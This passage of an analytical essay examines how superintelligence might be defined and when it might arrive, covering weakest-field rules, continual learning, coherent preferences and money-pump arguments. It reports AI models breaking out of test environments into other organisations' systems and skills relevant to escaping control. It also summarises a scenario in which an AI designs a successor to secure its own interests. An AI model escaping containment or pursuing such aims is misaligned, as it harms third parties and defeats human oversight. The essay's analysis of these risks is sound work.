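The formula's 95 percent cut-off is arbitrary, as 90 or 99 would be, and so is the division of tasks into families. If the AI in the example leads in every branch of mathematics, an examiner could count 36 branches as separate families. The AI would then lead in 38 of 40 families, or 95 percent, without having improved at anything. Weighting the families by importance would prevent this, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

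Even within one field, whether AI counts as superhuman can depend on the length of the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2025 comparison in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the AI. Agents have improved since then, but the comparison shows that short and long versions of the same work may need separate scores.

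### Claims that superintelligence is here or arriving

In August 2026 Elon Musk and Sam Altman suggested that AI may already have reached the "singularity", the point after which people can no longer predict or control technological progress. Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open problems in mathematics, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. The term "singularity" refers to the pace of change rather than the number of fields in which AI must lead, but Musk soon used the two ideas together.

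Several scientists rejected the August claims. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the hacks on companies that had not properly isolated the systems they were testing, and saw no evidence of superintelligence in them. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, said that true AGI must be good at all cognitive tasks, while current systems are good at mathematics and coding but poor at common sense. He also warned against judging by the feeling that progress has suddenly become steep, because an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it.

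Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology at New York University, called the idea that AI had passed the singularity "laughable". He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten tasks that an AGI should do at least as well as the best human experts, including writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Marcus's standard for AGI is close to other people's standard for superintelligence, so the interval between the two is shorter by his definition.

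These objections came before the Riemann proof. The proof weakens any doubt about AI's ability in mathematics, but Seth and Marcus were asking for ability across a broad range of fields, which the proof doesn't show.

Musk was more definite after the proof. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," he wrote on 22 November, as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reports. He named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes his forecast from the end of August that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. This suggests that Musk thought superintelligence could arrive before AI reached that level, unless AI had reached it more than a year early.

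Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He wrote that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot came close to matching an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes two of his critics. One said that the teenager had in fact had 17 years of training. The other said that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying customers, however one defined "level 5", the industry's term for full autonomy.

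Most of LeCun's examples are physical, so they count only if physical skills are on the list. Genewein and colleagues leave out forecasts about robotics, and on the Kardashev-style scale a system without a body can skip the physical score if it meets stricter standards for coordination and predictive accuracy. LeCun's point about practice is harder to dismiss, because learning a new skill from 20 hours of experience is a cognitive ability. He was comparing it with the billions of hours of driving data available to AI developers.

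Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more cautious than Musk. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on the same day, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He accepts that AI doesn't yet surpass people in every field, but thinks the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence". In his view, models lack specialised know-how, connections to the systems where work is done, and the results of experiments.

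Wang bases his forecast for other fields on AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. According to Raj (2026) in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Wang thinks those problems already required more intellectual ability than most people's everyday work. Over the next two years, developers dealt with many of the practical obstacles, and AI became much better at coding, cybersecurity and long tasks. Wang expects the same to happen in other fields now that AI has helped to solve a far harder problem.

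That history gives Wang's argument some support, but a problem that is hard for people is not necessarily hard for AI. A model can do well in advanced mathematics and still have trouble counting loops. Mathematics also has an advantage that most fields lack, because an AI can use a program such as Lean to check whether its proof is valid. Nobody can check a company's ten-year strategy in the same way.

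Genewein and colleagues require superintelligence to be superhuman in virtually all fields, so they would not count success in mathematics alone. They exclude AlphaGo, which beat the best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one field. A general-purpose model that led in only a few fields would also fall short.

### Whether the weakest field sets the date

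Under the weakest-field rule, superintelligence arrives only when the last field crosses the human level. That field may not be the one with the lowest score today. Suppose the AI in the example doubles its common-sense score every year but improves at strategy by only 5 percent a year. Common sense would rise from 0.4 to 1 in about 16 months, while strategy, which starts at 0.6, would take more than ten years. A forecaster who follows this rule therefore needs to know how fast each weak field is improving, as well as where the AI currently fails.

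An AI's weakest field matters in practice because many jobs need several skills at once, and a failure in one can ruin the result. An AI that wrote excellent software and negotiated well could still bankrupt a company by entering the wrong market. People could take over the tasks it did badly, but their speed would then limit the work. Genewein and colleagues expect such tasks to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

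The main objection is that an AI could transform the world while still being bad at many things. Turner thinks performance on individual tasks matters less than whether an AI acquires the combination of skills it needs to operate strategically and independently. He told NDTV that the most important skills for a system that might not follow human intentions are persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. An AI with all three could be very dangerous even if it could not fold laundry. He expects strategic thinking to improve as people give AI larger responsibilities, such as running a company.

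Turner's view still includes a weakest-field rule, but for far fewer fields. The AI in the example scores 1.2 in persuasion but only 0.6 in strategy, so it lacks the combination he describes. Its poor score in common sense would matter only if strategy depended on common sense, which it probably does to some extent. The August profiles show a similar split in current AI, with social understanding, which may help with persuasion, among its strongest abilities and planning among its weakest.

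The summer's hacking incidents show that an AI can do harm with less than superhuman skill. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Crowcroft described their methods as those of a "script kiddie", an unskilled attacker who relies on ready-made tools. If he is right, the incidents are weak evidence of superintelligence, but they support the view that AI can affect the world before it becomes superintelligent.

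Wang's argument implies that the decisive field is instead AI research. He calls it "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), and concludes that AI can soon automate it. An AI that was excellent at research could work on its own weaknesses, so its ability in its weakest field might catch up soon afterwards. This would work best for weaknesses that better software can fix. Household robots may also need new hardware and long practice in real homes, so they could take much longer.

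The weakest-field rule therefore still works as a definition, but the argument about decisive fields makes the resulting date less useful as a warning. AI's skill in persuasion, strategy and cybersecurity is a better guide to when it could escape human control, and its skill in AI research is a better guide to the speed of progress. AI could become superhuman in either area years before it surpasses people at everything.

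## Whether superintelligence needs continual learning

A language model that spends a week on a hard proof retains nothing from the work unless someone saves the result and shows it to the model again. A mathematician would have learned new methods and gained a better sense of which ones fail. Many researchers therefore think the most important ability AI still lacks is continual learning, which would let it keep such lessons without a new training run.

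An AI capable of continual learning could improve in its weak fields while people used it, so its abilities might not stay uneven for long. Researchers disagree about whether an AI could become superintelligent without continual learning, and about whether the definition of AGI already includes it.

### How current models adapt

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. The developer repeats this over an enormous collection of human writing. Later stages train the model on examples of good answers and on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have begun to use as much computing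 power as the first, or more. After training, the developer stops changing the weights and releases the model.

From then on, the model can adapt only to its context, the text in front of it, which includes the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any added documents. A model can learn a good deal from its context. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing an essay with a model, one passage at a time. He rewrote its poor first suggestions and showed it his versions, and after about four paragraphs it began to make good suggestions. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style.

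Software can carry some information from one session to the next by saving notes or whole documents, searching them when a new question comes in, and adding the relevant ones to the context. The model itself doesn't change. When an assistant recalls the name of a user's daughter, the model is reading the name from a saved note, although the user may think it has learned it.

To put a lesson into the weights, someone must train the model again. Fine-tuning, a short training run on a small set of examples, costs far less than training from scratch, but people still have to collect the examples and check that the new version has not become worse at other tasks.

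### Why models do not update their weights in use

The best-known difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old skills. A toy model with two weights shows how this happens. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. Suppose both weights are 1, so the model correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. It must now learn to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The second weight has no effect on this answer, so training raises only the first weight, to 3. The model now answers 4 instead of 2 when both inputs are 1.

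The toy model could have learned both lessons, because weights of 3 and −1 give both correct answers. Training on the two examples together would have found those weights. Developers do something similar when they mix many subjects in one training run. A model that learned on the job would be trained on its lessons one after another. Since each of its weights contributes to many skills, it would need some way to protect or rehearse what it already knew.

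Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, thinks this problem is "totally curable". He and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they base their confidence on an algorithm called continual backprop. They were discussing investment with their interviewers that day, so they had a commercial reason to sound confident.

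Another difficulty is that feedback is often slow or missing. A program can mark a mathematics answer at once, but a lawyer may wait years to find out whether a contract was sound, and many customers never explain what they disliked. People can learn from much less feedback than models. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a teenager learning to drive doesn't need a teacher to correct each mistake, because people have a robust internal sense of how well they are doing. AI researchers call this sense a value function, and nobody has published a way to give a model one that works as well across so many tasks.

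A model that learns from its own work can reinforce its own mistakes. If it wrongly infers that a customer likes short reports, it may treat the customer's silence as confirmation. Updates can also erode skills the model already has. If each daily update destroyed 0.2 percent of its remaining skills and nothing restored them, less than half would remain after a year (0.998^365 ≈ 0.48). Developers test a model before they release it, but they would have to keep testing one that changed every day. Copies in different jobs would each need their own tests.

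### A memory score of zero

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to measure what current models lack. They define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. They use a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide this thinking into ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

One of the ten is long-term memory storage. It has 4 points for linking pieces of information, such as a name and a face, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. The sample questions are easy for most people, and include naming a person met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

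OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 points in total, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. The mathematics score rose from 4 to the full 10 points, and the score for solving unfamiliar problems rose from 0 to 7. But both models scored zero on every part of long-term memory storage. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the zeros are good evidence about the models of 2025 but weaker evidence about later ones.

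A high total score can hide a lack of long-term memory. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could count as generally intelligent, however many points it earned elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that an AI with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results with averages that make it harder for strong abilities to compensate for weak ones. On one such average, GPT-5's score for working (short-term) memory falls from 43.8 percent to 1.9 percent because the model had no working memory for sound. But the recalculation uses the original scores, so it isn't independent evidence that the models lack memory.

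The zeros also depend on what counts as memory. A model with a file of notes can reproduce a shopping list perfectly, but Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and document searches "capability contortions" because they use one strength to make up for a weakness elsewhere. An employer might not care if the work was good. The scores show that the models had no memory of the human kind, but they don't measure how much the models could achieve with substitutes.

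### The case that superintelligence must keep learning

Sutskever puts learning at the center of his idea of superintelligence. He told Patel that the term "AGI" had misled people, because humans themselves don't meet its standard. They lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines a superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to start, and who could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. He agreed with Patel that he meant a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows how to do them all.

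Sutskever believes that people have a better way of learning as well as a better starting point. Evolution may have prepared humans to see and move, which their ancestors did for millions of years, but mathematics and programming are too recent for the same kind of preparation, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than a model needs. He concludes that current AI lacks some general principle of learning. He has ideas about what it is but would not discuss them, so outsiders cannot assess them. He also admits that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could be an obstacle.

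Patel bases his case on ordinary work for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for these tasks. He rated them five out of ten and found no way to make them improve as his human editors had. He compares the use of written instructions to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. No student would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became.

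Patel was describing one person's experience with models now more than a year old. The saxophone example also favours his side, because playing an instrument is a physical skill that is unusually hard to put into words. Many office skills are easier to describe, though perhaps not how to judge which clip an audience will enjoy.

A developer could try to teach a model every useful skill before release. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts this approach. He recounts a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel agrees, but thinks it would not be worth the trouble, because other laboratories prepare their slides differently and the biologist does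 a hundred other small tasks that need judgement. He argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

Sutton and Javed make a more general version of this argument, which they call the big world hypothesis. In their view, the world is far more complex than any mind or simulation, partly because it contains many other minds. Training beforehand therefore cannot cover everything an agent will meet, so the agent must keep learning about the part of the world it is in. As an example, Sutton told his interviewers that he cared what they were thinking at that moment and could not have learned this from artificial data.

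One of the interviewers objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that engineers had to compare those simulations with real roads and fix them by hand, which is possible only for problems that justify a large team. In Sequoia Capital's interview, he proposes that agents instead build their own simulations and correct them from experience. The big world hypothesis strongly supports the claim that an agent must adapt to its surroundings. It gives weaker support for changing the agent's weights, because an agent could sometimes adapt by reading about its surroundings in its context.

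Byrnes doubts that language models can become continual learners. He told Shapira in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* that he studies how human brains can found companies and invent science and technology from scratch over time. He works on reinforcement learning and pays little attention to language models. Goertzel's complaint that current models lack a creative spark is separate, because a system could learn from every day's work without ever having an original idea.

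### What 10,000 copies could learn in a year

Patel makes the most direct argument that continual learning could produce superintelligence. He expects that copies of an AI will do different jobs across the economy, learn as they work and combine their lessons, so that one AI learns to do every job in the world. He thinks such an AI might soon be a superintelligence for practical purposes, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

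Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI start work in 10,000 different jobs, at human speed and for human hours. In one year they gain 10,000 person-years of experience, as much as 250 people gain in forty-year careers. If the developer can merge all the lessons, every copy begins its second year with the experience of all the others.

The total exaggerates how expert the merged AI would be. It would have one year of experience in each of 10,000 jobs, and what it learned in accounting would not make it a great radiologist. Some lessons also take more than a year to learn, such as whether an investment was wise. If all 10,000 copies worked as radiologists instead, together they would see more scans than any radiologist ever has, but they would learn many of the same lessons.

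Much of what a worker learns is useful only at one company, as Patel himself stresses, and companies may refuse to share it with competitors through a common AI. But if merging works, the argument still holds even if only a tenth of the experience is useful elsewhere, because the merged AI would gain 1,000 person-years, or 25 careers, in a single year.

Merging is harder than copying. Suppose two copies of the toy model start with both weights at 0. What one copy learns on its job raises its first weight to 4, and what the other learns raises its second weight to 6. Averaging the copies gives weights of 2 and 3, so the merged model has only half learned each lesson. An average of 10,000 copies would keep one ten-thousandth of a lesson that only one of them had learned. Adding the changes would work here, but if both copies had learned the same lesson and raised the same weight, the sum would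 be twice as large as it should be.

Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies of a model could quickly share averaged weight changes while they learn. If the copies did this after every small step, their common weights could gradually settle on values that suited all their jobs. But the copies would then have to stay identical, so none could specialize.

In another arrangement, which Patel credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, agents would specialize in different jobs and bring their lessons back to a central "hive mind", which would absorb them in batches. The agents might also send back records of what they did and saw, but Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. For example, medical records might show that patients who received a certain drug died more often than others. If doctors gave the drug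 only to the sickest patients, an AI that learned from the records alone could wrongly conclude that the drug was harmful.

The merged AI would know more than any person, and it could combine knowledge from different professions without needing separate specialists to confer. That would help it compete with the large groups of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. But if it only matched a competent worker in each field, it would fall short of the margin that the AI Futures Project requires. When Patel asked whether broad deployment would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever predicted rapid economic growth. He found it hard to say how rapid, because the world is big and parts of it move at different speeds.

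### The case that notes and retraining are enough

Some researchers expect AI to do most jobs without learning on the job. Patel's essay quotes Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who argued on Patel's podcast that AI could automate white-collar work within five years even if progress in AI stalled completely. Bricken thinks it is easy enough to collect data on each kind of task and train a model on it. Patel thinks that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stalled. They disagree about how much of a job one can describe in advance. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to the essay, accepts that nobody has solved continual learning but is less sure that so much depends on it.

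Longer contexts would reduce the need to store lessons in weights. If a model could read everything that had happened in a job so far, it could adapt to that job as Patel's writing assistant adapted to his style. But long contexts require a lot of computation, because a standard language model compares each word in its context with every other word. A context 250 times as long, roughly a working year instead of a working day, needs about 62,500 times as many comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues add that very long contexts can overload a model's attention, and they do not expect the method to work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful, and describe newer designs in which computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

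Notes take less computation because the model reads only the relevant ones. Genewein and colleagues compare them to human culture. People have become much more capable over recent history with almost no change in their genes, because each generation inherits books, tools and methods. A model with unchanging weights could become more capable as its notes accumulated, and some people already call this continual learning. But the model would have to reread its notes each time it needed them, whereas reading a textbook also changes people's brains, so they do not have to look up every step again.

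Notes also leave things out. Patel used a programming assistant that periodically replaced its record of a session with a summary. The assistant would often undo improvements they had worked hard to make, because the summary omitted the reasons for them. Better summaries would prevent some of these errors, but they would not help with knowledge that nobody knows how to write down.

Frequent retraining could put such knowledge into the weights. If a developer retrained a model every three months on records of its work, each lesson would reach the weights after about six weeks on average. That delay would hardly matter for general skills in law or medicine, which change slowly, but it would matter to a biologist who needs the model to recognise her slides by Friday. Retraining therefore suits lessons that many users share, and notes suit lessons that concern only one user.

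The hive mind that Patel describes could work through frequent retraining, if the developer trained the model on batches of pooled experience. The pooling argument requires an efficient way to extract lessons from experience, but not necessarily weights that change during the working day. Nobody has yet shown a method that works as well as human learning across ordinary jobs.

Another reply to Patel is that developers could build an AI that is superhuman at AI research and let a million copies of it solve continual learning. Patel considers this very implausible. People have sought a general learning algorithm for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without the basic learning abilities of a child will find it. He also argues that AI companies do not act as if they expect this, because they pay to train models in web browsing and financial spreadsheets, skills an automated researcher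 would not need.

The companies' behaviour is weak evidence, because they also need products to sell in the meantime. Researchers also don't need to have an ability themselves to work out how to build it, just as engineers who could not fly built aeroplanes. Patel's stronger point is that research takes months, and a good researcher learns from failed experiments along the way. But experiments in AI research produce code, numbers and written results, so notes may preserve most of what a researcher needs. Patel makes a similar exception for software engineering, which he calls very text-based. AI might therefore be able to automate AI research before it could replace his video editor.

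### The theoretical ideal is a learner

Genewein and colleagues make a theoretical point that supports Sutskever's picture. AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale, is a learning algorithm that starts without knowledge of its particular environment and revises its beliefs with every observation. It should therefore be compared with a language model's design and training method together, not with the finished model, and the comparison should use average performance over a whole lifetime of learning.

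Which system ranks higher can depend on whether performance is measured at release or averaged over several years. Suppose a frozen expert system scores 80 every year, while a learner scores 20 in its first year, 60 in its second and 100 every year after that. The expert system is much better at release. After six years both have an average of 80, and after ten years the learner's average is 88. Most definitions of superintelligence describe what a system can do but not how long it has had to learn. Sutskever's 15-year-old would not meet them on its first day but might several years later.

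The comparison with AIXI does not prove that a practical superintelligence needs changing weights. Genewein and colleagues also allow for comparing a trained model with a version of AIXI that has seen the same training data. They add that a more specialised system may do better than AIXI on a limited set of tasks. Training can also teach a model to learn, so a model that has seen enough different problems may become good at working out new ones from its context without changing its weights. Genewein and colleagues think such arguments give some support to the idea that developers could reach superintelligence by extending current methods. But they call the arguments incomplete and still list continual learning among the practical weaknesses of today's models.

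### How the requirement affects the interval

Continual learning could be necessary for AGI, only for superintelligence, or for neither. Suppose, purely for illustration, that everything else AGI needs is ready in 2029, everything else superintelligence needs takes two more years, and researchers solve continual learning in 2033.

| Continual learning is necessary for | First AGI | First superintelligence | Interval |
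|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, and so also for superintelligence | 2033 | 2033 to 2035 | 0 to 2 years |
| Superintelligence only | 2029 | 2033 | 4 years |
| Neither | 2029 | 2031 | 2 years |

If AGI needs continual learning, AGI and superintelligence both arrive later, and the interval between them does not grow. It might even vanish if other researchers had finished the rest of the work on superintelligence by 2033. If that work had to wait for AGI's help, superintelligence would arrive in 2035. Forecasters have reason to expect a longer interval only if they think that superintelligence needs continual learning but AGI does not.

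Most people who stress continual learning treat it as a condition for AGI. Genewein and colleagues write that an AGI-level system would be able to learn continually. Hendrycks and colleagues include it in their definition, since a system without long-term memory cannot reach 100 points. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes its absence as one of the biggest obstacles to truly general-purpose models. Patel defines AGI as, roughly, AI that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and he thinks current models cannot do so partly because they do not learn on the job. These views are reasons to expect AGI later but, combined with the pooling argument, also to expect superintelligence soon after it, because the first AGI would already be able to learn from all its copies.

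If the first large language models were already AGI, as Agüera y Arcas believes, and superintelligence needs continual learning, then the time it takes to develop continual learning is part of the interval between AGI and superintelligence. That time could be short if AI helps with the research. In the example, superintelligence would still arrive in 2031 if automated researchers solved continual learning by then.

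Continual learning could also arrive in stages. In June 2025 Patel predicted a sudden jump in the value of AI once it could learn like a person, though he expected flawed early versions first. By December he put more weight on gradual progress and thought that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He compared it to learning from context, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and researchers are still improving. He expected competitors to match each advance quickly, so no company would gain a runaway lead. On this view, copies of an AI would at first pool only some kinds of lessons, and there might be no clear date when AI acquired the ability.

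Patel also expects that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning without automating all knowledge work, and that he will then say AGI needs something else as well. He once thought general understanding and reasoning would be enough for AGI, but changed his mind when models acquired much of both and still could not do most jobs.

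## Whether superintelligence needs lasting, integrated preferences

An AI that learned from every job might still have no aims beyond its current one. A person who founds a company in January is usually still trying to make it succeed in December, and much of what she does in between serves that purpose. But a language model works on the task in its current instructions, and then another user gives it different ones. Some researchers doubt that a system without lasting aims could be superintelligent. Others think it could, and that lasting aims determine only whether an AI acts as a single agent.

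In this debate, a preference is a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the AI has feelings.

### Persistence, consistency and control

"Integrated long-term preferences" combines three properties. Preferences persist if the system still has them next month. They are consistent if they don't contradict one another, so a system that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. They control the system if they determine what all its parts do. People's preferences often have one of these properties without the others. A smoker may have wanted to quit for ten years, but the wish does not stop him from smoking.

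A language model that gets new instructions for each task has some of each property. During the task, the instructions serve as its aim and control most of what it does. That aim ends with the task, unless saved notes carry it into the next session. Habits that training put into the weights, such as politeness or a refusal to help build weapons, persist across tasks. Every copy shares these habits, but they don't give the copies a common goal. If the buyer and the seller of a house each use a copy of the same model to negotiate, one copy tries to lower the price and the other tries to raise it. Consistency is a matter of degree, and researchers have tried to measure it.

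### The case that long projects need stable aims

Developing a drug takes years and thousands of decisions about molecules, suppliers, trials and permits. If the person in charge wanted a painkiller in March and a sleeping pill in June, much of the work would be wasted. An AI managing such a project would also have to keep working toward the same result.

Nate Soares made a general version of this argument in a 2023 essay. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that completes them must keep noticing when it is off course and finding another way to the same result. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which describes what a system does and not what it feels. In his view, developers who train AI to complete long tasks are also training it to want things, because both involve the same behaviour.

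In a related argument, Steven Byrnes concludes that a powerful AI must care at least partly about future outcomes, although it could care about other things as well. He distinguishes preferences about the future state of the world from others, such as a preference for acting politely now. An AI that cared only about acting politely now would have no reason to choose a plan that works over one that fails.

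These arguments show that something must hold an aim for as long as a project lasts, but not that the aim must outlast the project or that one aim must control all of a system's projects. For example, an AI could spend eight years developing a painkiller and then drop that aim.

Some people expect more integration than this. They argue that a mind's long-term aims will gradually override its short-term impulses, because only the long-term aims lead it to plan ahead. The reply is that training and surroundings may shape a mind more than its own plans do. If developers mostly reward an AI for short tasks, they may keep strengthening its short-term impulses.

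### The money pump

The best-known argument for consistency concerns an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agent starts with A and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers.

| Swap | Reason | Now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | Prefers C to A | C | $1 |
| C for B | Prefers B to C | B | $2 |
| B for A | Prefers A to B | A | $3 |

After three swaps the agent has what it started with and is $3 poorer. A trader could repeat the cycle until the agent ran out of money, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

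A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. No such function fits this agent, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). An agent with a utility function can handle uncertainty by maximising expected utility, which means weighting each possible outcome's number by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total.

Many people argue from such examples that a superintelligence will have coherent preferences, or something close to them. They reason that agents that do not maximise utility according to coherent preferences are vulnerable to dominated strategies, which leave them worse off than another available strategy would, and that a superintelligence is unlikely to follow such a strategy. The essay *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* sets out this argument and disputes it.

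The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues that an agent can avoid such losses even if its preferences are incomplete, meaning it doesn't rank some pairs of options. For example, an agent may have no preference between a job in a museum and a job in a park, and still have none after the museum adds $1,000 to the salary. An agent that valued the two jobs exactly equally would choose the museum after the raise.

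An agent with incomplete preferences seems vulnerable to a loss. It could give up the better-paid museum job for the park job, then give up the park job for the museum job at the old salary, and end up $1,000 worse off. Thornley proposes that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the better-paid museum job refuses the same job at lower pay. It avoids the loss, yet no utility function describes its preferences, because the park job would have to be equal in value to two museum jobs that differ in value.

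According to the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the coherence arguments, asked Thornley for an example of something such an agent would do. The museum and park jobs suggest one. An agent that left the better-paid museum job for the park will refuse the ordinary museum job, but an agent that has the same preferences and started in the park may accept it. No single ranking of the three jobs explains both choices, but an observer who saw only one of these careers could easily mistake the agent for a utility maximiser.

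Thornley's rule shows that an agent can avoid being exploited without ranking all its options. However, the agent needs some lasting memory, because the rule requires it to remember which offers it has turned down. The rule also does not protect the agent with circular preferences.

The essay offers a different counterexample, a scientist who searches for alien life. The search could end in an invasion, a peaceful meeting or a Nobel Prize, and she has no good way to estimate the chances. The essay concludes that she cannot rank the search coherently, although searching isn't a dominated choice. This is less convincing than Thornley's case. Her uncertainty about the result doesn't make her preferences contradictory, and if she values the search for its own sake, she can rank searching above not searching.

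Another objection is that the circular agent's loss may not be a reason for it to change its preferences. The agent paid $1 each time because it thought the new item was worth more than the old item plus a dollar, so by its own judgement it lost $3 and received three improvements. Even if it does want to change, the money pump doesn't show which of the three preferences it should give up, so the argument is of little use for predicting what a coherent AI would want.

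The blogger DragonGod objects that no known intelligence has the kind of preferences the argument predicts. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* defines a strongly coherent system as one that always tries to maximise one fixed utility function. Humans and other animals instead have values that influence them in some situations and not in others. Evolution favoured friendship because it helped people survive and have children, but people value friends for their own sake. DragonGod thinks deep learning, the method behind current AI, is also unlikely to produce strong coherence, but labels the whole post low-confidence speculation.

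Several replies to the post accept part of this. One predicts that AI agents will have many values and will remove the contradictions they notice and care about, but won't adopt a single utility function, because that would mean giving up some of their existing values. Another points out that an agent without a fixed goal can still build an agent that has one.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI called "Agent-4" is already far better than people at AI research but has many conflicting drives. It designs its successor, "Agent-5", around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. So in this scenario, superhuman research ability comes before a unified aim. If events followed that order, integrated preferences would be a product of very capable AI and not a condition for it.

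### Superintelligence as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superintelligence could be a large collection of systems that each do a limited task with limited time and resources, rather than an agent. He called this "comprehensive AI services". One service might propose molecules for a new drug, another might predict which are poisonous, and a third might plan the trials. Building new AI services would itself be a service, so the collection could grow to cover almost any task, with the people who order the work supplying the aims.

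Such a collection could meet Genewein and colleagues' expert-group definition of superintelligence because that definition concerns results. A working drug counts as a result whether or not the services that developed it shared an aim.

Coordinating the services is the hard part. If one service finds that a molecule is poisonous after another has spent a month preparing to manufacture it, a person or another service must decide how to continue. If people make every such decision, they will slow the work down. If a planning service decides, it must keep the same aim until the project ends, and Soares's argument applies to it. But a service planning a painkiller and one planning a bridge would still not need to share an aim.

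Bounded services might also not stay bounded for long. A user could ask a question-answering system what it would do if it had a certain goal and certain tools, and then connect its answers to those tools. This would turn the service into an agent without making it more intelligent.

Human experience also suggests that ability and integration can develop separately. People become more capable by studying, earning money or making influential friends. They may use other methods to find out what they want overall, such as taking a long holiday to think or trying a different way of life. Someone can spend years trying to find this out and achieve little else. One reply is that this sets the standard for coherence too high, because a person can have many different wishes and still be coherent, as long as her efforts to satisfy one don't needlessly defeat the others.

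*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein first published in 2023. One group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent generally seemed less coherent. The rankings are impressions, and the questions about coherence combined pursuing one definite goal with avoiding self-defeating behaviour. A thermostat does well at pursuing one goal because it has only one thing to do. Google is far more capable than it was with ten employees, though its parts probably work together less smoothly.

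### Evidence that models' choices are becoming more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether each of 23 language models made consistent choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, then asked again with the order reversed.

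Since models do not always give the same answer, the researchers assigned each outcome a bell curve of possible values, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

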